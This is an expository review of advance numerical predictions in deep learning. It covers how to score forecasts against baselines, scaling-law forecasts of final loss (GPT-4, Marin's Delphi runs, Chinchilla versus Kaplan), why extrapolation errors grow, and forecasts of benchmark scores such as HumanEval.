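# Advance Quantitative Predictions in Deep Learning: The Track Record and What Made Them Succeed

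## What counts as an advance prediction and how to score it

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, produced today's language models mostly by trial and error. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) grant that theory plays little role in everyday practice but argue that a "learning mechanics" able to make accurate numerical predictions is emerging. An advance prediction is a checkable statement of an experiment's outcome, fixed before anyone knows the result. Researchers have made such predictions about how well a language model will perform at the end of an expensive training run, which settings will work on a larger network, and how a model's behavior will change after further training. Some came within a fraction of a percent, others missed badly, and some apparent predictions are really explanations that researchers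 wrote after they knew the result.

### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function that chains together many simple operations. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and large language models have billions of them. Training begins with random parameters and changes them in small steps. At each step a computer runs the network on some examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

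$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ is the set of all parameters, L is the loss, and ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The learning rate η sets the step size. It is one of several hyperparameters, which are settings a person chooses before training starts.

Loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in ten. Test error is the same kind of measurement on examples not used in training. It matters more because a network with enough parameters can memorise its training data.

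Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. For language models, researchers usually estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes an openly released model, lists 6.7 billion parameters and 7 billion tokens, so the rule gives 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations, close to the stated 3 × 10²⁰. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions.

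### Who knew what, and when

A prediction and an explanation can contain the same equation and differ only in what the researchers knew when they wrote it down. That knowledge determines which of four grades the evidence gets.

The strongest kind of advance prediction is the dated forecast, which the forecaster publishes or logs with a date before the result exists. Psychologists call this practice preregistration. It lets outsiders compare the plan with the report, but *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) notes that the plan must be detailed enough.

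A novel prediction is one that researchers derive from a theory and then test themselves. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) probably makes one. It derives how fast loss should fall as training data grow from the statistics of a body of text, then compares the result with trained networks. On the WikiText collection, the measurements agreed with the predicted range at all 8 points within their margins of error. On TinyStories, they agreed at up to 10 of the first 12.

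Readers have to trust that a novel prediction was made before the result was known. This requires more trust in deep learning than in most sciences. Gal (2015) observed in *The Science of Deep Learning* that one person can devise a theory, derive a prediction and code the experiment in a single day. Physics splits the work between theorists and experimenters, so a prediction is often documented before anyone tests it.

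A backtest fits a rule to part of the existing data and scores it on the rest. An after-the-fact explanation ranks last because its author knew the result and built the explanation around it.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), illustrates why it matters whether a prediction comes before the result. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts heads for the next flip. Another writes down predictions for 100 flips beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone trusts the second person's prediction for flip 100, because only that person has shown any sign of a reliable method.

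A theory that can be adjusted to fit any result has not passed a test when it fits one. Chemists once held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Selective reporting is a second problem, because if a researcher tries twenty ideas and publishes the one that worked, chance might explain the result. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) warned that a hyper-competitive field encourages people to claim they had predicted such results all along. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) adds that the choice of dataset and performance measure offers the same temptation.

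Some scholars do not accept that the timing of a prediction adds support in itself. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" because people who commit themselves early usually have independent reasons, and those reasons provide the support. Colin Howson gave the example of someone who draws many tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, counts the black ones, and infers the proportion in the urn. The data support that estimate very well even though the estimate came from them. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) similarly argues that readers can spot poor theorizing without a registered plan.

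Keynes seems right in principle, but his argument helps only readers who can see how a theory was developed, and deep learning papers often don't show this. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on how performance changes with scale. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, and 19 supplied analysis code. Readers who lack this information can use the date of a prediction as a substitute.

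Backtests count for the same reason. Philosophers call evidence "use-novel" if nobody used it to build the theory, even if it already existed. Runs that a researcher holds back from the fit meet that standard in principle. But the researcher may have seen them, or may try ten formulas and keep whichever does best on the held-back runs, which makes those runs part of the fit. To guard against this, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted their curves on networks of 4 to 34 million parameters, used networks of 67 and 134 million to make decisions during the research, and kept the 268-million-parameter networks for the final evaluation. Such a backtest deserves more trust than one that only splits the runs into fitting and test sets, though less than a forecast of a run that nobody has started.

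### Six kinds of reasoning

A prediction also needs a source for its number. The cases in deep learning draw on six formalisms, or kinds of reasoning:

- A fitted law is a simple curve that researchers fit to small training runs and extend to larger ones.
- A solvable model is a simplified learning system whose behaviour a theorist can calculate exactly.
- A limit argument derives a rule by requiring that a network's behaviour stay stable as its size grows without bound.
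- A competition argument predicts which of two internal solutions training will favour, from their relative cost.
- A worst-case bound is a proved ceiling on error that holds for every data distribution its assumptions allow.
- A judgement is an estimate that a person or an AI model gives without an explicit calculation behind it.

Worst-case bounds need to be scored separately, because a bound can be correct but useless if it is far above every actual outcome. The other five give an expected outcome, which can be too high or too low.

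### Scoring

A percentage error means little without a comparison. The natural one is a cheap rule that anybody could have used. Lourie and colleagues tried to predict how loss depends on the hyperparameters as networks grow. A formula that ignored any change with size had a mean squared error of 0.0100 on the largest networks. A richer formula, in which both the best settings and the sensitivity to them shifted with size, scored 0.0101, and a small neural network did worse at 0.0155. The extra machinery had bought nothing. (A version that let only the best settings shift reached 0.0066, but the ranking depended on details of the fitting.)

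Those results also show why the number of free parameters matters. Each of these adjustable constants in the forecasting formula can fit noise in the data. To estimate how well a formula will predict new data, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike took the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data it was fitted to, then subtracted one for each free parameter. Held-out data provide a more direct test. *Skaling* (2026) tests several formulas on 112 high-compute training runs after fitting them to runs that used less compute. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the error of the standard additive law and less than that of a rival with far more parameters. The standard law's error rose to 3.47% on the runs with a near-optimal balance of model size and data, so a single average can hide larger errors on some kinds of runs.

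How far a prediction extrapolates also matters, and the useful measure is the ratio of the target run's compute to that of the largest run in the fit.

The score should also reflect how surprising the prediction was. Karl Popper held that only risky predictions should count, meaning those that would probably fail if the theory were wrong. Predicting that a larger model will have lower loss carries almost no risk, but predicting a figure to three digits is risky unless a rival rule already gives the same figure.

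#### A worked example

Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model would have some loss. The usual fitted law, in the form that Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, set out, separates this floor from the rest:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

C is compute, L∞ is the irreducible loss, and the second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows. Such an equation is called a scaling law, and α is its exponent.

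If a model has a loss of 2.3 and the lowest achievable loss is 1.7, a forecast that misses by 0.2% is off by 0.0046. That is about 0.8% of the reducible loss of 0.6, roughly four times the reported 0.2% error.

If the exponent is 0.05, doubling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, which lowers it from 0.600 to about 0.580. The forecast error is a bit over a fifth of that reduction, equivalent to misjudging the compute budget by a sixth. The forecast is accurate enough to show whether a large run has gone wrong, but not accurate enough to detect a new technique that saves 10% of the compute.

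This comparison depends on the assumed exponent. According to KubeDojo's *The Scaling Laws*, a teaching text, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found the 0.050 exponent in 2020, but they fitted it to the whole loss, with no separate floor. If the exponent is applied that way, a doubling would cut the loss by 0.078 and the error would be only 6% of the gain. Anyone who quotes an error as a share of the gain from a doubling has to state which loss the exponent describes.

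The baseline is a guess that the loss will stay the same as in the largest run used for the fit. Suppose that run used 300 times less compute than the target, as in the Delphi forecast, which Marin registered in advance and which came within 0.2%. Under the same assumptions, the smaller run's loss was about 2.50, so the baseline would have missed by 0.20. The forecast removed roughly 98% of that error.

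### Why errors grow with distance

On a graph with logarithmic axes, reducible loss against compute is a straight line with slope −α. If the line passes through the right point at the largest fitted run, C₀, but the exponent is off by δ, then the logarithm of the forecast at compute C is off by

$$\delta \times \ln(C/C_0)$$

So every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of error. If an exponent of 0.05 is off by 0.005, the forecast of reducible loss is off by about 1.2% at 10 times the compute, 2.3% at 100 times and 2.9% at 300 times. For the forecast to be within 0.8% at 300 times the compute, as in the example, the exponent must be accurate to within about 0.0013.

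Nobody knows the exponent exactly, because it comes from a handful of noisy runs. Lourie and colleagues worked out how noise in each run reaches the forecast when the floor is known. For K runs at positions u₁ to u_K on the logarithmic axis, with average ū, an error in run j moves the forecast at position u* by that error times

$$h_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(u_*-\bar{u})(u_j-\bar{u})}{\sum_k (u_k-\bar{u})^2}$$

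The smallest and largest runs have the most leverage. With four evenly spaced runs and a target five steps beyond the last, a 1% overestimate at the largest run raises the forecast by about 2.2%, while the same error at the smallest run lowers it by about 1.7%. If the errors are independent and of typical size σ, the uncertainty in the log of the forecast is σ√(1/K + (u* − ū)²/Σ(u_k − ū)²). Far from the data, the second term is much larger than the first, so the uncertainty grows in proportion to logarithmic distance.

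Those errors can be large. Lourie and colleagues found that small networks are very sensitive to their hyperparameters. When they tried 4 configurations at each size, no scaling law appeared, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

The floor adds to the problem because researchers have to estimate it from the same runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in the floor distorts the exponent. In the worked example, using a floor of 1.6 instead of 1.7 would shrink the exponent calculated from losses of 2.5 and 2.3 by about an eighth.

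In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found two curves that fit artificial data with errors within 1% of the best possible, but at 300 times the fitted range differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. With the exponent and floor of the worked example, such a factor corresponds to only about 6% of total loss, but it is far too large an error for deciding how much compute to buy. On four real sets of training runs, curves that fit at least as well as the standard procedure's curve differed by factors of 14 to 146, although part of that spread arose because the procedure failed to find the best fit.

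Comparisons between designs have the same problem. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, that place a stabilising step called normalization at different points. When they fitted a separate floor for each version, the curves crossed beyond the tested sizes and the version that had been harder to tune came out ahead. When they fitted one shared floor, the other version stayed ahead. They preferred this other version, partly because it scaled better within the measured range, where the curves are most reliable. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond its data a scaling law stays accurate.

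## Forecasting the final loss and best size of large language models

Researchers extrapolated learning curves long before language models became expensive. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured how error fell as they added training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, error followed a power law, and a better network design lowered the curve without changing its exponent. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found power laws relating language-model loss to model size, data and compute, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Later that year Tom Henighan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, added a constant to the power laws to represent the irreducible loss.

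These curves are used to forecast the final loss for a given compute budget and to decide how to split that budget between a larger model and more data. Forecasters have done much better at predicting the loss than at choosing the split.

### How to make a loss forecast

1. Fix a recipe, meaning a rule that sets the network's shape, the data mixture and the training settings for any compute budget.
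2. Train models at several small budgets. At each budget, try several model sizes and keep the one with the lowest loss.
3. Fit the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to those losses. Here b is negative and c is the irreducible loss.
4. Put the large run's compute into the formula and record the answer before the run finishes.
5. Train the large model and compare.

A computer normally fits the formula, but with three budgets, each ten times the last, the fit can be done by hand. Suppose the losses are 3.00, 2.70 and 2.47. The first tenfold step lowered the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.23. Under the formula, each drop is the previous one multiplied by a fixed factor, here 0.23/0.30, or 0.767. The next two drops should therefore be 0.176 and 0.135, which gives a loss of 2.16 at 100 times the largest budget. All the drops beyond the largest budget, including those two, add up to 0.76, so the floor is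 1.71.

If the middle loss were 2.71 instead of 2.70, the factor would become 0.828 and the floor would drop to 1.32, but the forecast at 100 times the budget would move only to 2.11. So a forecaster can know very little about the floor and still predict the loss of a much larger run to within a few percent.

### GPT-4

The best-known loss forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Extensive tuning was impractical for a run of that size, so OpenAI wanted training methods that behaved the same way at every scale, and it used the forecast to check that they did. OpenAI fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the final loss and C is training compute, to smaller models trained with the same methods. It measured the loss on code from its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started and used no partial results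 from it.

It is not entirely clear how far OpenAI extrapolated. It says the fitted models used "at most 10,000x less compute than GPT-4", which could describe the smallest of them or the largest. Elsewhere it gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000 times less. The cautious reading is that the largest fitted run used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI reports that the scaling law predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", and its plot shows GPT-4's point on the fitted curve. But it gives neither the predicted nor the measured loss as a number, and it scales the compute axis so that GPT-4 equals 1, so nobody outside the company can calculate the error. The claim that the prediction came before the result also rests on OpenAI's account, which makes this a novel prediction rather than a dated forecast. The report is decent evidence that the method worked, but it shows little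 about how accurate the prediction was.

### Marin's forecasts

Marin, an open research project, has published much more. It trained the models in its Delphi suite with the same recipe, at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. The largest has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens. Marin had forecast its final loss to within 0.2%, using models trained with about 1/300 as much compute.

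A law like this extrapolates only if the large runs are as well tuned as the small ones. Two parts of Delphi's training recipe address settings that normally need adjusting as runs grow. The first concerns weight decay, whose best amount usually changes with the length of the run. Delphi's optimizer (the rule that turns slopes into parameter changes) keeps each of the network's main weight matrices at its initial overall size. This makes weight decay unnecessary, so Marin dropped it.

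The second part is the learning rate, which has to fall as training gets longer. Marin multiplies it by

$$\left(\frac{T_0}{T}\right)^{0.3}$$

where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For a Delphi model trained on 7 billion tokens the factor is 0.74. For the 25-billion-parameter model it is 0.19.

*Meta Models* (2026), a study of machine-learned forecasters, scored the Delphi team's forecast on all seven runs beyond the fitted range: three at 10²¹ operations, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. The average error was 0.0182 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The 0.2% error on the largest run is less than 0.006 nats for any loss below 3. If both figures concern the same loss, the forecast must have missed the other six runs by about 0.02 nats on average, more than three times its miss on the largest. The 0.2% was therefore partly luck, and an error of up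 to about 1% is a fairer guide to the method's accuracy. That is still far better than the standard law in model size and data, which missed by 0.149 nats on average when *Meta Models* fitted it to the 81 smaller runs.

*Meta Models* also tried TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. TabPFN learned corrections to the standard law from the same 81 runs, and its average error was 0.0093, half that of Marin's forecast. But it was tested on runs that already existed, and its error on the largest run was 0.032, much larger than Marin's.

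Marin's next dated forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model, a design in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for any one token. At 10²³ operations, that implies roughly a trillion training tokens. The team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before launch, about a month before Liang's post of May 2026. The run had finished by the time of the post. According to the site that carried the post, the run beat the forecast, but the site didn't give the measured loss, so the forecast was too high by an unknown amount.

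A third case, *Meta Models*' own forecast for a later Marin run (the "hero run"), went less well. The researchers froze the forecast in version control on 25 August 2026, about five hours before the run's next evaluation. To make it, they gave TabPFN 77 checkpoints (measurements partway through training) from four smaller runs, plus five evaluations from the first 3.84% of the hero run. They also archived the forecast from Marin's official law, L = 1.5 + AC^(−α), which used only the smaller runs.

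On 24 September the public log listed the hero run as crashed, about 15% of the way through. On the 14 evaluations available by then, TabPFN's average error was 0.0216, against 0.0576 for Marin's law. When the researchers withheld the five early evaluations, TabPFN's error rose to 0.0788, worse than Marin's, so its advantage came from having data from the start of the run rather than from its more sophisticated method.

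All 14 results fell inside TabPFN's 90% intervals, though neighbouring points on one curve are far from independent tests. The forecast final loss was 2.031, with an interval from 1.850 to 2.455. The run had already reached a loss of 2.2525 when it crashed, so the interval was wide enough to include final losses higher than that.

Using early results from a training run improves forecasts on average, but not reliably. *Meta Models* found that giving TabPFN the first 20% of each of the seven large Delphi runs cut its error on the rest from 0.058 to 0.025, but only four of the seven forecasts improved. OpenAI chose not to use GPT-4's early results, which made its forecast more difficult but also a cleaner test.

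### The best size for a given budget

To choose a model size, researchers need a law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the cost of a finite model and the third is the cost of finite data. Compute ties the two together through C = 6ND, so a larger model leaves fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves one unknown:

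$$L(N)=E+A\,N^{-\alpha}+B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data. Solving for N and D gives

$$N^{*}=G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad D^{*}=\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad G=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

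The exponent on N* is called the allocation exponent. If α and β are equal, it is 0.5, and model and data should grow at the same rate. If β is smaller than α, meaning that loss falls more slowly with data than with model size, the exponent is below 0.5 and more of any extra compute should go to data.

Substituting N* and D* into the law gives a loss of E plus a constant times C^(−αβ/(α+β)), the same form as the L(C) that OpenAI fitted for GPT-4. A one-variable law like L(C) gives the loss along a single path across the two-variable surface L(N, D), and forecasting along that path doesn't require knowing the rest of the surface.

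### A wrong forecast and its correction

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute raised to an exponent of about 0.73. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found an exponent of about 0.5, which means that model size and data should each grow 3.2 times for the same increase in compute. With a thousand times the compute, the model would be 155 times larger and the data 6.5 times larger under Kaplan's exponent, while both would be about 32 times larger under Hoffmann's.

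Developers had followed Kaplan, which, as Lourie and colleagues note, produced a generation of under-trained language models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on about the same number of tokens, roughly one per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would be about four times smaller than Gopher and train on about four times more data. They then used about the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large text collection, and scored better on most benchmarks.

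The expected gain can be calculated from the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, the model-size term is 0.052 and the data term is 0.251, which added to E give a loss of 1.99. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.083 and 0.163, and the loss is 1.94. By this calculation, making Gopher larger could have lowered its loss by at most 0.052, while training it on more data could have lowered it by up to 0.251.

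A difference of 0.057 nats is only about 3% of the total loss, but with these constants reducible loss falls slowly with compute, as C^(−0.15). A well-proportioned model could therefore have matched Gopher's loss with roughly a quarter of the compute. A bad allocation rule can stay in use for two years because loss changes slowly around the best size. A badly proportioned model still has a loss close to the curve, and the waste shows up only when somebody trains a better-proportioned one.

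The Chinchilla experiment was a real test because the prediction came first and went against what the field was doing. But it did not determine the exponent precisely, because it compared only two models, and a model with 50 or 100 billion parameters might also have beaten Gopher. DeepMind had also changed a few other things between the two models, including the optimizer.

The published constants also had a problem, because they imply an allocation exponent of 0.28/0.62, or 0.45, which is lower than the 0.49 and 0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues got from two other methods. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, reconstructed the data from a figure in the original paper and refitted the law. They found exponents of about 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data, which give an allocation exponent of 0.51. This small correction brought the law closer to the results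 of the other two methods and strengthened Hoffmann and colleagues' conclusion.

### Why Kaplan's exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule length for every run, so the learning rate had not yet come down in runs measured partway through, and those runs looked worse than they should have. This explanation was reasonable, but later work found that other causes mattered more.

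Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song (2024) traced much of the difference to how Kaplan's team counted parameters, which left out the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The embedding can hold more than half of a small model's parameters, but its share is tiny in a large model. For example, a network might have 19 million parameters in its main body and 26 million in its embedding. If the body grows 100-fold while the network keeps its proportions, the embedding grows only about 4.6-fold, because its size depends on the network's width alone. The total then grows about 45-fold. Counting only the body therefore makes the best size appear to grow much faster than it does. Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla's law over Kaplan's range of sizes, using Kaplan's way of counting, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

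Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) reran the experiments instead. They started from Kaplan's procedure, got an exponent that was too high, and changed one thing at a time. Three changes brought it close to Chinchilla's: counting the compute in the network's last layer, shortening the warmup, and tuning the optimizer separately at each scale. Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero. A warmup of fixed length takes up most of a very short run. At a small budget, larger models get the fewest steps, so a long warmup hurts them the most and the best size looks smaller than it is. This effect disappears at large budgets, so the best size appears to grow faster with compute than it really does. Porian and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate at the end of training, which was central to Hoffmann's explanation, was not essential for recovering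 Chinchilla's exponent.

All of these errors were largest in the smallest models and shrank as the models grew, so they changed the slope of the line. An error of the same size at every scale would have shifted the line up or down without changing its slope.

Even well-run small experiments may overestimate the exponent. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, Zhao and Ren (2026) reanalyzed 245 of the Chinchilla runs and got an exponent of 0.67 from the lower-compute ones, nearer to Kaplan's figure than to Hoffmann's. Two versions of a correction for curvature lowered it to 0.56 and 0.53, and cut the extra loss from choosing the wrong size at high compute by 57% and 76%. Their theory suggests that if a network learns many kinds of structure at different rates, the exponent changes as compute grows, so no single straight line is right everywhere. The exponent also depends on the data, and Zhao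 and Ren cite estimates from 0.52 to 0.58 on filtered text.

How parameters are counted matters far less for forecasting loss. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting them, with and without the embedding, in models as small as 4 million parameters, and each gave a reasonable scaling law.

### A case from particle physics

The same method works on data other than language. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They fitted the two-variable law to 136 small models trained at ten compute budgets, the largest of which was 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Then they trained five larger models, using up to 113 times that much compute.

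| Parameters | Compute (operations) | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The average error was 0.26%. Under the fitted law, the best loss at the largest budget used in the small runs is about 0.84. Guessing that the loss would improve no further would have missed the biggest model's loss by about 10%, so the forecast removed nearly all of that error.

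The five results are not fully independent, because all five models trained on the same 3 billion jets. The data term, which makes up most of the predicted loss, is therefore the same in every row. In effect, the experiment tested that term once and the much smaller model-size term five times. The measured gain from the smallest model to the largest was 0.028, and the forecast was 0.024.

The small runs used each jet at most once, while the large runs went through the collection about 2.8 times. Uslu and colleagues scored the large runs on training loss, which could partly reflect jets the network had already trained on. The forecast still held up, even though the large runs also used a batch size (the number of examples per training step) 32 times larger. But the researchers can't say whether training on a new jet helps more than training on a repeated one.

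The fit was a much weaker guide to the best model size. Its allocation exponent was 0.21, with a plausible range from 0.17 to 0.30, which implies that nearly all extra compute should go to data. Taken literally, the law puts the best model for the full collection at or below 100,000 parameters, smaller than any model the team trained. Uslu and colleagues treat this figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate at most. The irreducible loss was also uncertain and could be anything from zero to about 0.2. This uncertainty did not harm the loss forecast, much as the poorly determined floor in the three-run example hardly changed the answer.

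### When small runs mislead

Poor tuning is the most common way for small runs to go wrong, and it makes the forecast for the large run too optimistic. Lourie and colleagues drew training settings at random and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. At 4 million parameters 7.9% did, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries the same few settings at every size will therefore miss the best loss by the most on the smallest models. This makes the fitted curve steeper than the true one, so it predicts too low a loss for the large run.

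More tries help, at a rate that depends on how many settings really matter. In Lourie and colleagues' analysis, the gap to the best loss after M random tries shrinks as

$$M^{-2/\gamma}$$

where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. If γ is 4, halving the gap takes four times as many tries. If γ is 1, it takes about 1.4 times as many. They found that γ falls towards 1 as models grow, so small models need the most searching. Fortunately they are also cheap: by their reckoning, one run at a billion parameters costs as much as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

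Even hundreds of runs are not enough to determine the irreducible loss. Lourie and colleagues fitted several scaling laws to separate samples, each of 128 runs on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied so much.

A forecast of loss can fail when the training data changes. *Meta Models* used a public collection of models trained on 25 data recipes to predict the loss of models at the two largest sizes. The average error of the predictor, TabPFN, was 0.018 when it was given each model's recipe and 0.112 when it was not. Among models of the same size, the recipe accounted for 99% of the variation in loss. A loss curve from one mixture of text is of little use for predicting loss on another unless somebody has trained small models on both.

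The formula can be wrong too. In the Chinchilla law, a larger model always has a lower loss for the same amount of data, so the law cannot describe a large network that memorises a small dataset and gets worse on new text. It also assumes that extra data help small and large models equally. Houyi Li and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2025 with a law called Farseer, in which the benefit of data depends on model size, but Farseer has many more adjustable constants.

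Fitting a separate power law for each fixed ratio of tokens to parameters is one of the simplest methods in the *Skaling* comparison, and it did surprisingly well on the high-compute runs, which came from Farseer. Near the best balance of model size and data, where the Chinchilla law did badly, its average error was 0.77%, slightly below the 0.88% of the formula that *Skaling* proposes. Similarly, on the Delphi runs, Marin's forecast for its own recipe was much more accurate than the Chinchilla law fitted to the same suite. Fixing how model size and data grow together makes loss easier to predict, but it can't show whether a different allocation would have been better, which is how Kaplan's allocation went unchallenged.

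Finally, the fitting procedure can fail without anyone noticing. The usual method starts a search from a grid of initial guesses and keeps the best curve it finds. Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four sets of real runs, including Delphi and Meta's Llama 3, and found that this curve's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. On the Llama 3 data, a search from 32 starting points found a better curve than a search from 3,125.

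Their alternative divides the space of possible curves into boxes and computes the lowest error that any curve in each box could have. It discards the boxes where that error is too high and keeps splitting the rest. This produces a curve whose error is provably within a known margin of the best, along with the highest and lowest forecasts from any curve that fits nearly as well. A forecaster could register that range instead of a single number. The range would still cover only curves of the assumed form, so it would not have prevented the error in Kaplan's exponent, which came from the training runs themselves.

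## Forecasting benchmark scores from smaller models

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, researchers would not know what the finished model will be able to do. They measure that with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks scored by the share a model gets right. Forecasts of these scores have been less accurate than forecasts of loss, typically missing by a few percentage points and sometimes by more than ten. Part of the error comes from how the scores are calculated.

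### Why a smooth loss can give a jumpy score

Suppose that an answer is 20 tokens long and counts only if every token is right. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of getting a token wrong, and that errors on different tokens are independent. The accuracy on whole answers is then the per-token accuracy raised to the 20th power:

| Compute | Per-token accuracy | Whole-answer accuracy | Negative log of whole-answer accuracy |
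|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.04% | 7.71 |
| 10 | 84% | 3.1% | 3.49 |
| 100 | 92% | 18.9% | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 44.2% | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 66.8% | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 81.8% | 0.20 |

On a test of 100 such questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would get about three right. Two more tenfold steps would take the score to 44. Per-token accuracy rose gradually throughout. The last column falls by roughly half at each step, which is a near power law that a forecaster could extend. But measuring the smallest model's accuracy of 0.04% takes thousands of attempts.

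In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined "emergent abilities" as skills that are absent in small models but appear in larger ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the table. Others think some of the jumps are real. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance becomes predictable only once pretraining loss falls below a threshold. Lourie and colleagues reviewed this work in 2026 and concluded that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

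The jump matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, whichever side is correct. A forecaster needs a quantity that changes smoothly and is already measurable in small models.

### GPT-4's coding forecast

OpenAI used the logarithm in this way. Besides GPT-4's loss, it forecast how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks in Python. It fitted

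$$-\,\text{mean}\big[\log(\text{pass rate})\big] = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a given problem, the mean runs over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The fitted models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI says it registered the predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. It did so privately, so this is a novel prediction, like the loss forecast.

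OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a plot for only the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's result was close to the predicted curve. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. It gives no numerical errors for any group.

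The exclusions were fair because they depended on the smaller models and not on GPT-4's results, but they narrow the claim. The method only works on problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts. It therefore cannot predict performance on tasks that small models never solve, where a new ability would be most surprising.

Models with the same benchmark score can also have different mean log pass rates. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its average pass rate is 50% and its mean log pass rate is −0.69. If it solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%, the average is still 50% but the mean log is −1.20. OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's score on HumanEval as a whole, which was 67%.

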